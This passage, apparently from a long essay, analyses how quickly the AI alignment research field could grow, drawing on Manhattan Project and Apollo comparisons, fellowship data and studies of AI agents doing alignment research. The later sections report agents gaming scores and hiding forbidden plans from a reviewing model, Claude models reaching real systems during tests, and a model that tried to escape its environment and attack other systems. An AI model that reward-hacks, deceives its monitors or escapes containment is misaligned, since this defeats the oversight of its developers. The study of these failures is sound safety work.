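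These are actual counts, so they are better evidence than impressions from interviews. They show that a shortage of willing supervisors didn't limit the size of MATS in those rounds. Good supervisors may still have been scarce, because MATS asks experts which research directions are worth supporting and may have rejected some would-be supervisors on quality. It may also have lacked the staff or housing for more fellows.

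Mentoring also takes less commitment than managing staff. Many mentors have a full-time job elsewhere and advise one or two fellows for only a few months. An employer needs someone to manage junior staff all year and deal with projects that fail. There may be enough people to mentor but too few to manage, which would explain both sets of evidence. Employers find research managers particularly hard to recruit, although a good manager need not be an outstanding researcher. Managers at Apollo's contractors played a similar role. They corrected their engineers' work, which left NASA's smaller staff free to look for larger problems.

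MATS has started a programme for experienced researchers, with a route for people from neighbouring fields. It will take up to 30 people a year, for six months to two years each. Even if all 30 become supervisors, they will be few compared with the 2,000 or more fellows who finish other programmes each year.

Two organisations that run programmes for newcomers have argued that competent generalists (people who can run a programme, manage staff or start an organisation) are scarcer than researchers. They report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five meet the basic requirements. They count over 20 fellowships for researchers and about seven for generalists, the latter with around 300 places in 2026.

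The fellowship numbers are fairly reliable, but the claim about vacancies comes from conversations with about 30 senior people and from the organisations' own hiring. The jobs also require a strong commitment to AI safety and a good knowledge of the field. Employers can usually hire an accountant or a lawyer without either, but programme managers and heads of operations are hard to find because they have to decide which projects and people deserve support. An employer that required less commitment would have more candidates, but might hire people who steer the organisation in another direction.

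A shortage of support staff can hold back a growing technical group. NASA's Space Task Group had to hire its own administrative staff when it left Langley. A field that trains seven researchers for each generalist may have the same problem. But the organisations making this argument were advertising a new three-month programme for generalists, so they had a reason to stress the shortage.

The case for more grantmakers, who investigate proposals and decide which to fund, has the same weakness, since Coefficient Giving made it in a recruitment post. It estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, possibly over $100 million, and that most of that money would go unspent for another year if it hired one person fewer. It had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied, and it often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned.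 By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants in AI safety.

A sceptical reader replied that he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. He added that another fund brings in temporary grantmakers for a month or two and gives away millions based on common-sense judgements. If that works, he saw no reason to delay funding. The recruiter, Luke Muehlhauser, answered that some groups want to depend less on a single funder, and that others could spend more but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. He most needed people to find gaps in the field and persuade someone to start an organisation to fill them, which takes far more time than reading applications.

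Coefficient Giving's later spending suggests that this shortage was real but less of a limit than it sounded. Coefficient Giving still described staff time as its main constraint, yet it was on course to nearly triple its commitments in a year, partly because it shortened investigations and required fewer people to approve each grant. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking with him. He wants to set up an institute on AI safety for mathematicians. The faster process may lead to more bad grants, but it will take years to tell.

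Of the three claims, the one about supervisors has the most independent support, because employers made it in interviews and it is likely in such a young field. But the only large dataset, on would-be mentors, partly contradicts it. The other two claims rely mainly on the experience of the organisations doing the hiring. Data on how long each kind of vacancy stays open and how fast its pay has risen would help, and Goolsbee studied scientists this way, but employers have published very little. The three shortages may have a common cause. All of these jobs need people with several years in the field, and few people worked in it a few years ago.

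### How many alumni stay

MATS publishes more about its former fellows than most programmes do. In the first half of 2024, 72 people from its first four programmes answered a survey. Of these, 78 per cent were working on alignment, with 49 per cent in a job or internship and 29 per cent doing independent research (MATS, 2024). Fewer than half of those who replied clearly had a place in an organisation, and many independent researchers live on short grants.

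Only 46 per cent of the alumni, or 72 of about 157, answered the survey, and roughly 56 of those who answered said they worked on alignment. If none of the non-respondents did, the true rate would be 36 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be 90 per cent. People who are doing well in a field are more likely to answer a survey about it, so the true rate was probably below the 78 per cent found among respondents, but well above 36 per cent.

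MATS later gave a figure of 80 per cent for people who took part before 2025. It now says that 75 per cent of those who took part before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security. The fall could mean that recent fellows are finding fewer jobs, or only that they have had less time to look. A rough comparison of several other fellowships also found a figure of around 80 per cent, but it used no fixed definition of working in AI safety. Short remote programmes probably keep a smaller share of their participants in the field than MATS does.

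All of these figures come from the programmes or from people close to them, and programmes use them to attract applicants and funding. In an analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 replies, MATS (2026) warns that the people who answered were mostly the engaged and successful ones. The fellowship may also not be the reason fellows stay in the field, since someone who beats 2,000 other applicants to a place might well have found a job in alignment without it.

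### How programmes judge quality

Fellows' research ability is harder to judge than whether they stay. In the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, former fellows gave the new fellows' research plans a median mark of 76 out of 100, and audiences gave the final presentations a median of 86. Mentors rated their likelihood of recommending the programme to other researchers at 8.2 out of 10, but that measures how much they liked MATS rather than how good the fellows were.

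More recently, MATS has relied on mentors to rate each fellow on subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026). These ratings are better than a mark for one presentation because the mentor has watched the fellow work for weeks. But each mentor has a different standard, and the mentors change from one programme to the next.

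Publications are easier to count. MATS says its fellows have co-authored more than 215 papers, which other researchers have cited over 17,000 times. But MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) calls publication a narrow outcome and notes that the mentor, the project and later opportunities all affect it. A fellow who joins a well-known researcher's nearly finished project may get a much-cited paper, while another who spends ten weeks finding out that an idea doesn't work may publish nothing.

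These measures don't show whether MATS fellows have become better or worse as the programme has grown. One of its leaders says each group has been better than the last, citing mentors' ratings, jobs found and coding test scores. The head of another organisation in the field thinks the typical fellow has become worse. In his view, half of them could not explain at the end of the programme why AI might threaten human survival, and they lose interest when he brings up strategy. The MATS leader disputes that, but accepts that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, and considers this an improvement.

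MATS and its critic may both be right, since they mean different things by a good researcher. MATS's evidence is about whether fellows can carry out a project, and the improvement in that skill is believable, given how many applicants MATS can now choose from. The critic cares more about whether fellows can tell which projects matter, which a coding test doesn't measure. Mentors' ratings can't settle this either, because newer mentors may mainly want people who are good at machine learning and rate those fellows highly.

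Kaiser found a similar change in quantum mechanics courses, where lecturers with large classes spent less time on questions that had no standard method. At MATS, the pressure comes partly from the job market. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60 per cent of fellows thought their publication record was an obstacle to a career in alignment, so they had good reason to pick a project that would produce a paper in time. One mentor thought most of the projects at a recent display of fellows' work were shallow. For his next group, he chose people who seemed happy to spend the whole programme thinking, even if they ended up with nothing to publish.

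## 2025–2026: AI systems doing alignment research

An AI agent is a language model that can run software and work through many steps without a person's help. A company with enough computers can run hundreds of copies of an agent, all with the same abilities. If agents can do alignment research well, the field could add labour much faster than it can hire people. The Manhattan Project and Apollo could not copy their researchers. Both used machines to save labour, but the IBM machines at Los Alamos, for example, could only calculate.

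Anthropic's researchers first tried using AI systems to do alignment research on a problem that Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI, which was how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. In spring 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents that proposed ideas and ran their own experiments did better than human researchers. But Burns and colleagues had already come up with the two-model setup and decided how to measure success.

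### Ten failures with a score

A broader study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small, publicly available language models:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
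| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise, such as a role-play |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in a document it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
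| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could not train the model to imitate Claude or any other leading model, use a larger model to write training data, or train on the test questions. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read their code and blocked methods that broke these rules.

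Three to five public benchmarks, or standard tests, measured each failure. The score on a benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect mark that the training closed:

share closed = (new mark − old mark) ÷ (perfect mark − old mark)

A model that improves from 40 to 70 per cent has closed half of its gap to 100 per cent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which stays low if any one benchmark improves little. For example, closing 80, 80 and 10 per cent of three gaps gives a geometric mean of 40 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 57. If one benchmark does not improve at all, the whole score is zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

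The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For each of the ten failures, their best method also raised the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best result closed 65 per cent of the gap, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72 per cent. The result is impressive for so little work, but it covers only the ten failures, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

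### The 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year, with an average of 2.5 years, and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and earned $150 an hour. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. They produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

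Anthropic does not treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, so it is probably partly luck. The scoring rule also put untested ideas at a disadvantage. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher might have learned from a single trial which benchmark was the problem.

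Anthropic's own summary, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), makes the difference between the agents and the human researchers look larger than it was. (The paper originally had a similar title, but its present one drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.) For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent. But the human figure is an average over six people's ideas, while the agents' figure averages the final results of whole searches. According to the summary, Claude's best method was only 20 per cent ahead of the best human proposal, which would mean that the best person closed between 60 and 70 per cent of the gap.

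Even so, the agents were cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about $4 an hour per agent. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $130, excluding the graphics processors. By comparison, one person's idea could cost $1,200.

Thirty runs in which agents started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which they chose their own direction. However, all the agents had read the same survey of research by people, and they mostly refined methods they found there. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals used one published technique. Chen and colleagues think the results support a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

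### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, two questions that no benchmark could score, taken from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike its training data. An agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

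The agents completed all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. But the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first hypotheses were sensible and resembled the researchers' early ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. On the personas question, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the researchers later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues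 repeated the data-table task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it made similar mistakes, though it spent its budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control. The agents had less time than the authors, who had spent months on their papers, but the agents left so much of their budget unused that a shortage of time or money is unlikely to explain their results.

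A larger test gave similar results. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), agents write follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences, and the original scientists set the conditions for success. Nine agents produced 135 papers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that 21 of the papers passed the checks on research integrity, such as whether the reported numbers matched the recorded results, and that none passed all three stages of marking. The marking may have been a little harsh, since an AI judge did it and one failed item was enough to fail a stage.

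The two main studies left different parts of the research to the agents:

| Part of the research | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People |
| Deciding what evidence would count | People, by choosing benchmarks | Agents, poorly |
| Proposing methods | Agents, well | Agents, well at first |
| Running experiments | Agents, well | Agents, well |
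| Judging the result | Automatic scoring | Agents, poorly, then the original authors |

Both studies used the same model, so the task probably explains much of the difference. An agent whose attempts are scored can try 150 methods and keep the best, just as a calutron operator could correct her machine by watching its dials. Without a score, the agent has to decide whether a failed test means the idea was bad or the test was flawed.

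Neither study asked an agent to choose a problem worth solving, the ability that employers in the field find scarcest. *Aligning Autoresearch* (30 October 2026) comes closer. It examines how people and agents create benchmarks together and finds that people are still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. These limits may not last. By November, companies had released stronger models than either study tested, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*.

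### Fewer people, or more experienced ones?

Wen and colleagues think a lack of human researchers is holding alignment back, because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If AI agents can do that work, the field may not need to hire thousands of people. Anthropic also expects AI to speed up research in general. In the document for its stock-market listing, quoted in Zvi's *AI #193*, it warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Companies list many possible risks in such documents, so the warning is weaker than a forecast.

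The opposing view is that experienced people become more valuable as agents run more experiments, because it matters more that someone has chosen the right thing to measure. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments from conceptual work, which includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. He expects agents to run a great many experiments before they are good at conceptual work, because there is no clear sign of whether conceptual work is making progress.

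The disagreement depends largely on how much alignment research can be scored automatically. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods, but because scoring was automatic, people needed to look closely at only the best few. If one expert had to spend a day judging each method, the work would take about seven years. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because the marking took days and needed experts on the exact question.

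Both views are probably right, but about different workers. Agents can already do much of the work of programmers who run experiments designed by someone else, so the field may need fewer of them. It would still need people to choose the problems and judge the results, and supervisors are already in short supply. Junior researchers usually learn to judge experiments by running them, so giving this work to agents might mean training fewer future supervisors. But a newcomer with agents could try many more ideas in a year and might learn faster.

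Cotton-Barratt thinks that if AI could do conceptual work well too, the alignment problem would be more or less solved. Human hiring would then matter much less, but someone would first have to show that the AI's work was good.

### Errors that reach later systems

Companies may use each generation of AI to help decide whether the next is safe. If an assessment wrongly finds a misaligned system safe, that system then helps with the research on its successor. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this could happen even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work.

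They expect an agent's mistakes to be harder to find than a person's. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Agents can also make mistakes that a person would be very unlikely to make. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming.

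Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose four safety checks each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault. The chance that all four miss it is 1 in 10,000 if the checks are independent, but could be as high as 1 in 10 if they share a blind spot.

Chen and colleagues' study had this weakness, because Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cases of cheating. The study found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the study reported. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models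 may not.

Human researchers also make mistakes that go unnoticed at first, but in most sciences later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because the experiment that exposes the mistake might be the release of a dangerous system. Chen and colleagues answer that their kind of task is safer to automate, since fixed benchmarks decide whether a method works. *ReSI* (2026), a later system in which agents repeatedly improve a model's safety, also puts every update through a fixed check. But a fixed check helps only if it measures the right thing and nobody has found a way to cheat it. In the tests in *Aligning Autoresearch*, current research agents did not locate such cheating well enough.

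## Whether alignment research could be staffed as quickly

Alignment research has no military draft to supply people, but it does have small versions of the other two channels that the Manhattan Project and Apollo used: university contracts and companies that reassigned their own staff.

### The draft, contracts and company staff today

Alignment research can't get staff the way the Manhattan District got its 3,500 technical soldiers, because no government conscripts people for the field or threatens to send them to the Army if they leave. Recruiters can search published papers for candidates, much as the Army searched its records, but candidates can decline.

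The closest thing to Bush's university contracts is the Alignment Project, a grant programme that the British government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. Its other funders include Canadian and Australian government bodies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Researchers stay at their own institutions, as they did under Bush, and receive £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing and advice from the institute's alignment team. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives affect behaviour, and a Stanford physicist who wants to make the outcome of training a model more predictable.

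The project started with £15 million and grew to £27 million, which was a lot for this kind of research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts the largest charitable funder's grants for technical alignment and oversight projects at around $12 million in the year before the launch. When the institute announced the grants, it said the next round would open in the summer. But UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A professor considering moving her whole group into alignment would want to know that there will be money after the first grant.

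Companies can reassign staff much faster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes an effort, begun in early April, to protect the company's systems from attackers and its own AI agents. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, more than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found there. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

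This resembles an aircraft company moving engineers from a missile to a Moon rocket, but Anthropic did not gain 150 alignment researchers. Anthropic's engineers were on loan, and much of the work was something a good engineer already knows how to do. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, reduced the number of accounts with access to its models, and retired old systems. These measures make it harder for someone to steal a model or for a model to escape, but they don't help researchers understand why a model would try to escape or how to train one that wouldn't.

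Anthropic acknowledges that its effort in the spring also overlooked security tests. In July it reported that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during such tests, because an outside company's test environment had been left connected to the internet. A company can quickly assign 150 engineers to known weaknesses, but someone has to identify those weaknesses first.

### How many people could convert

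Nobody has counted the people who could switch to alignment research, but there are counts of people who work on AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The total for the 21 countries it charts, which do not include China, is about 523,000. That is far too high an estimate of potential alignment researchers, since it includes people who use AI to study medical images or who work mainly on software.

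A narrower count is the 21,921 technical reviewers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference (NeurIPS, 2025). Many were presumably doctoral students, and some must already work on alignment, but most could probably run a machine-learning experiment without much help. The conference also had 1,985 area chairs, who each oversee the reviewing of a batch of papers, and 240 senior area chairs above them. These 2,225 people are a better guide to how many could lead research, though the figure leaves out those who were area chairs only at other conferences.

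Suppose alignment research has 1,000 people, between the count of 600 and the higher estimate of 1,300. Tenfold growth would take another 9,000. That is under 2 per cent of the AI authors and inventors, but about 41 per cent of the NeurIPS reviewers. If one in five of the newcomers had to be able to lead research from the start, the field would need 1,800 new leaders, which is four-fifths of the number of area chairs at the conference. So plenty of people have the right credentials, but it would be very hard to find that many experienced research leaders. Mathematicians, economists and cryptographers would add to the pool. The Alignment Project shows that some of them are interested, but not how many.

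Machine learning is a useful precedent because it has grown very quickly. Submissions to ICLR, one of its main conferences, rose from about 490 in 2017 to 19,525 in 2026, according to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026). That is about 51 per cent a year, not far below the growth of NASA's contractors. ICLR was a young conference and took some papers that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, so the whole field grew more slowly. Submissions to NeurIPS, which is much older, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, or 18 per cent a year, by the figures in its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Growth has continued since then, and ICML (2026), the third main conference, had 24,661 submissions and sold out for the first time.

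*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) separates growth in the number of papers into growth in the number of authors and growth in papers per author, crediting each author with an equal share of a paper. Between 2010 and 2025, nearly all the growth in computer science papers came from having more authors. Most people new to the main computer science preprint site had published before, so the expansion relied heavily on researchers with some experience. This is only mildly encouraging for converting researchers from other fields, because many of the newcomers may already have been computer scientists who hadn't posted papers there.

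The effect on quality is harder to judge. NeurIPS has twice tested how consistent its reviewing is, and submissions grew more than fivefold between the two tests. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* reports that both times, a different set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Growth apparently did not make the reviewing less consistent, but it was already so inconsistent that one acceptance is weak evidence of a researcher's ability. A much larger alignment field could not rely on conferences to find its best newcomers.

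### A growth estimate

A simple formula shows how far mentor capacity limits growth:

yearly growth = (share who can mentor × newcomers per mentor × share who stay) − share who leave

The share who can mentor is the fraction of people in the field who can turn a newcomer into a working researcher. Newcomers per mentor is the number each mentor trains in a year. The share who stay is the fraction of those newcomers who get a job in the field and keep it. The share who leave is the fraction of existing researchers who quit each year.

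Suppose a fifth of researchers can mentor, each mentor trains two newcomers a year, 80 per cent of the newcomers stay, and 5 per cent of existing researchers leave each year. The field then grows by 0.2 × 2 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.27, or 27 per cent a year. The 80 per cent is close to what MATS reports for its alumni, but the other values are guesses. Together they are probably not far off, because the result is just above the 15 to 26 per cent a year at which the field seems to have grown since 2022.

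At 27 per cent a year, the field would take nearly ten years to grow tenfold. At 21 per cent, the rate from the curve fitted to data since 2010, it would take about twelve. To grow tenfold in three years, it would have to grow by about 115 per cent a year. If nothing else changed, each mentor would need to train 7.5 newcomers a year instead of two.

Even 7.5 trainees per mentor is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that a fifth of newcomers can mentor others the following year. If newcomers need more than three years before they can mentor, the original mentors have to train everyone who joins in that time. In a field of 1,000, each of the 200 mentors would have to train 7.5 people in the first year, 16 in the second and 35 in the third, even if no mentor left. NASA's centre in Houston partly avoided this problem by hiring many people who could supervise others soon after they arrived.

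Senior researchers from nearby fields could do something similar for alignment. With the values above, an ordinary newcomer who stays leads to an average of 0.32 more researchers a year, because only one in five can mentor. A senior researcher who can mentor leads to 1.6, five times as many. The table starts with 1,000 people and assumes senior researchers from other fields need a year to learn the subject before they take on newcomers.

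| What changes | People after three years | Average growth per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 2,050 | 27% |
| No existing researcher leaves | 2,300 | 32% |
| Every newcomer stays | 2,460 | 35% |
| 100 senior converts join each year | 2,850 | 42% |
| Each mentor trains four newcomers | 4,020 | 59% |
| Twice as many people can mentor | 4,020 | 59% |
| 100 senior converts a year, and four newcomers per mentor | 5,440 | 76% |
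| 1,000 senior converts join each year | 10,050 | 116% |

Keeping more people helps only a little, since most newcomers already stay and few researchers leave. The number of mentors and how many people each can train matter far more. Getting a hundred senior researchers a year to switch to alignment seems achievable, given that the Alignment Project found 60 projects worth funding in one round. A thousand a year doesn't seem achievable, because three years at that rate would require more senior people than NeurIPS had area chairs.

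The formula also assumes that somebody will hire each newcomer. A field of 1,000 with these values trains 400 people a year and keeps 320. The fellowships already take more people than that, but there are too few jobs for them afterwards.

AI labour can increase the amount of research without adding researchers, but the size of the increase depends on what people still have to do. Suppose researchers spend 60 per cent of their time running experiments and 40 per cent choosing problems and judging results. If AI agents ran every experiment without taking any human time, each researcher could finish at most 2.5 times as many projects (1 ÷ 0.4). If the field also grew at its ordinary rate of 27 per cent a year, it would do about five times as much research after three years. With 200 senior converts a year, it would do about nine times as much.

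So a tenfold increase in research within three years may be possible even though a tenfold increase in researchers probably isn't. However, the estimate depends heavily on the 40 per cent figure. If people had to check agents' work so carefully that choosing and judging took 70 per cent of the time the whole project used to take, the gain would be only a factor of 1.4. Agents might also help with the other half of the formula by answering newcomers' routine questions, which would let each mentor take on more newcomers. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

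### Brooks's law

Hiring can also slow work down. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced people have to stop work to teach the newcomers. The number of pairs who may need to talk also grows faster than the team, from 45 among ten people to 190 among twenty. And some tasks have to be done in order, so extra people have to wait.

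Suppose five researchers have two months of work left on a project. Their manager adds five newcomers, who need two months to learn the project, and teaching them takes half of the original researchers' time during those months. After two months the team has done half of the work. All ten then finish the rest in two weeks, so the project is two weeks late. With six months of work left, the same newcomers would have saved six weeks. In this example they help only if more than three months of work remains, and the real figure would be higher because the example leaves out time spent on coordination.

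The law therefore applies best to a single project with closely connected parts and little time left. At Grumman, for example, adding staff and hours to the work on the lunar module's ground equipment brought no measurable improvement. Safety testing in the last weeks before a model's release could be similar. The law applies much less to a whole research field, where a new group in another city can study its own problem without slowing others down, unless it hires their senior people. It also applies less to staff whom a company reassigns, because they already know its computer systems and each other. That is one reason Anthropic could move 150 engineers and see results within a few months.

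Whether alignment researchers should train many newcomers now depends on how long the field has. Newcomers who take two years to become useful are worth training if the main problems will still be open in ten years. But if the most important decisions come in the next eighteen months, training them would use up experienced researchers' time when it is most valuable. Since nobody knows which is true, it makes sense for experienced researchers to spend some, but not all, of their time on training.

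### When the theory isn't settled

All of this assumes that more researchers would make progress. Perhaps the most serious objection is that the bomb and the Moon rocket rested on physics that people broadly understood, whereas alignment researchers disagree about what the problem is and what would count as solving it. *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, an online essay apparently from 2022, considers what would happen if a government gave dozens of leading AI scientists tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. It argues that the money would probably not be enough, because the scientists would have no shared understanding of the problem and no plan to follow, and that even 40 of the best would be unlikely to solve it in a few years.

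A reader of the essay made its contrast between alignment and the bomb more exact. The two main unknowns for a uranium bomb were how much uranium-235 it needed and how fast a plant could separate it. With invented numbers, if a bomb needs 50 kilograms and a plant makes 5 kilograms a month, the bomb will be ready in ten months, and a second plant will cut that to five. Anyone could calculate how much sooner more workers would finish the job. The physicists trusted the theory so much that they did not test the uranium bomb before using it. No such calculation exists for alignment, so nobody can say how much sooner twice as many people would finish the work.

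The contrast is slightly overstated, because the Manhattan Project also faced uncertainty. According to the same reader, early estimates of the amount of uranium needed varied by a factor of ten, so the work could have taken anywhere from one year to ten. Xenon also built up unexpectedly in the reactor at Hanford, but it shut the reactor down within hours, so the engineers knew they had a problem, whereas a mistaken idea in alignment could go unnoticed for years.

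The essay's doubt about whether top scientists would take part now looks misplaced. The 60 Alignment Project grants went to groups that include economics professors at Yale and MIT, and to an organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning. The essay's point about the lack of a plan has held up better.

The usual reply is that much alignment work does not need a complete theory. Someone can write a test for whether a model cheats, study how a model represents a particular idea, or close a gap in a company's security before researchers agree about the whole problem. Anthropic's work on its training tasks is an example. Models learn partly by trying large numbers of automatically scored tasks, and a model that can get a high score by cheating may learn to cheat elsewhere. In April Anthropic froze changes to these tasks for about a month and asked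 the people who had built them, most of whom were probably not alignment researchers, to test and fix their own. It flagged over 10 per cent of the tasks for faults and put those back only after someone had fixed them.

Anthropic then trained a model on 80 tasks that it knew models could cheat on. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems far more often than Anthropic's released models did. It took researchers to devise that experiment and interpret its results. But once they suspected that faulty tasks were doing harm, they could assign other people to find and fix them, much as Lawrence's scientists handed the calutrons to the Oak Ridge operators. Supervision still mattered, because Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about a task as false alarms.

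Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, seems just as easy to divide. Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) calls the basic work labour-intensive and proposes government data centres that would serve partly as a jobs programme for it. But it also describes a study in which OpenAI used its model GPT-4 to explain each of the 307,200 neurons, or small computing units, in the older GPT-2. Only about 1,000 explanations accounted for at least 80 per cent of what the neuron did, and OpenAI found most of those neurons uninteresting. The work was easy to divide, but single neurons were probably the wrong thing to explain, and ten thousand people with the same instructions would have had the same trouble. People were also no longer needed for this work, since GPT-4 wrote the explanations.

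So the objection is strong against hiring thousands of people to solve alignment, but fairly weak against hiring more people for testing, security and well-defined experiments. Fast growth would probably shift the field towards these more defined tasks because newcomers can start on them soonest. That would be useful as long as some experienced people kept asking whether they were the right tasks.

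### Recruiting senior academics directly

*Industrializing a small field*, an essay from August 2026, argues that funders should approach senior academics themselves, as Bush did. He recruited a handful of prominent people, such as the presidents of MIT and Harvard, who brought in others. AI safety funders mostly publish a form and wait for applications. As an example, the essay cites a small body of work on how one country or company could verify what another is doing with AI. That work borrows an idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who studied opponents willing to cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught. The essay found no public sign that any safety funder had offered the two cryptographers money to continue.

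This proposal addresses the right shortage, because senior people matter most in the growth estimate, and a professor who moves her group into alignment adds a supervisor as well as students. The evidence that funders don't already approach professors is thin, though, because there would be no public record if a professor turned them down. Coefficient Giving's quick grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman looks much like what the essay proposes, and the Alignment Project already pays several cryptographers, mostly for work on other questions.

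It may work less well than it did for Bush, who was recruiting for a war that few physicists needed persuading to care about. A professor today can take the money, describe her existing research as alignment, and change very little. To prevent that, someone who knows the field has to talk with her regularly about the problem, as the AI Security Institute's staff do with their grant holders. Each new group therefore takes some time from experienced people, who are already scarce, though much less than training the same number of researchers one by one would.

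### Research bounties

Another proposal is to pay for results. Researchers would post questions on a public website, funders would offer money for answers, and anyone could try to earn it. Someone rejected by every fellowship could still show what they can do, and funders would not have to choose people in advance.

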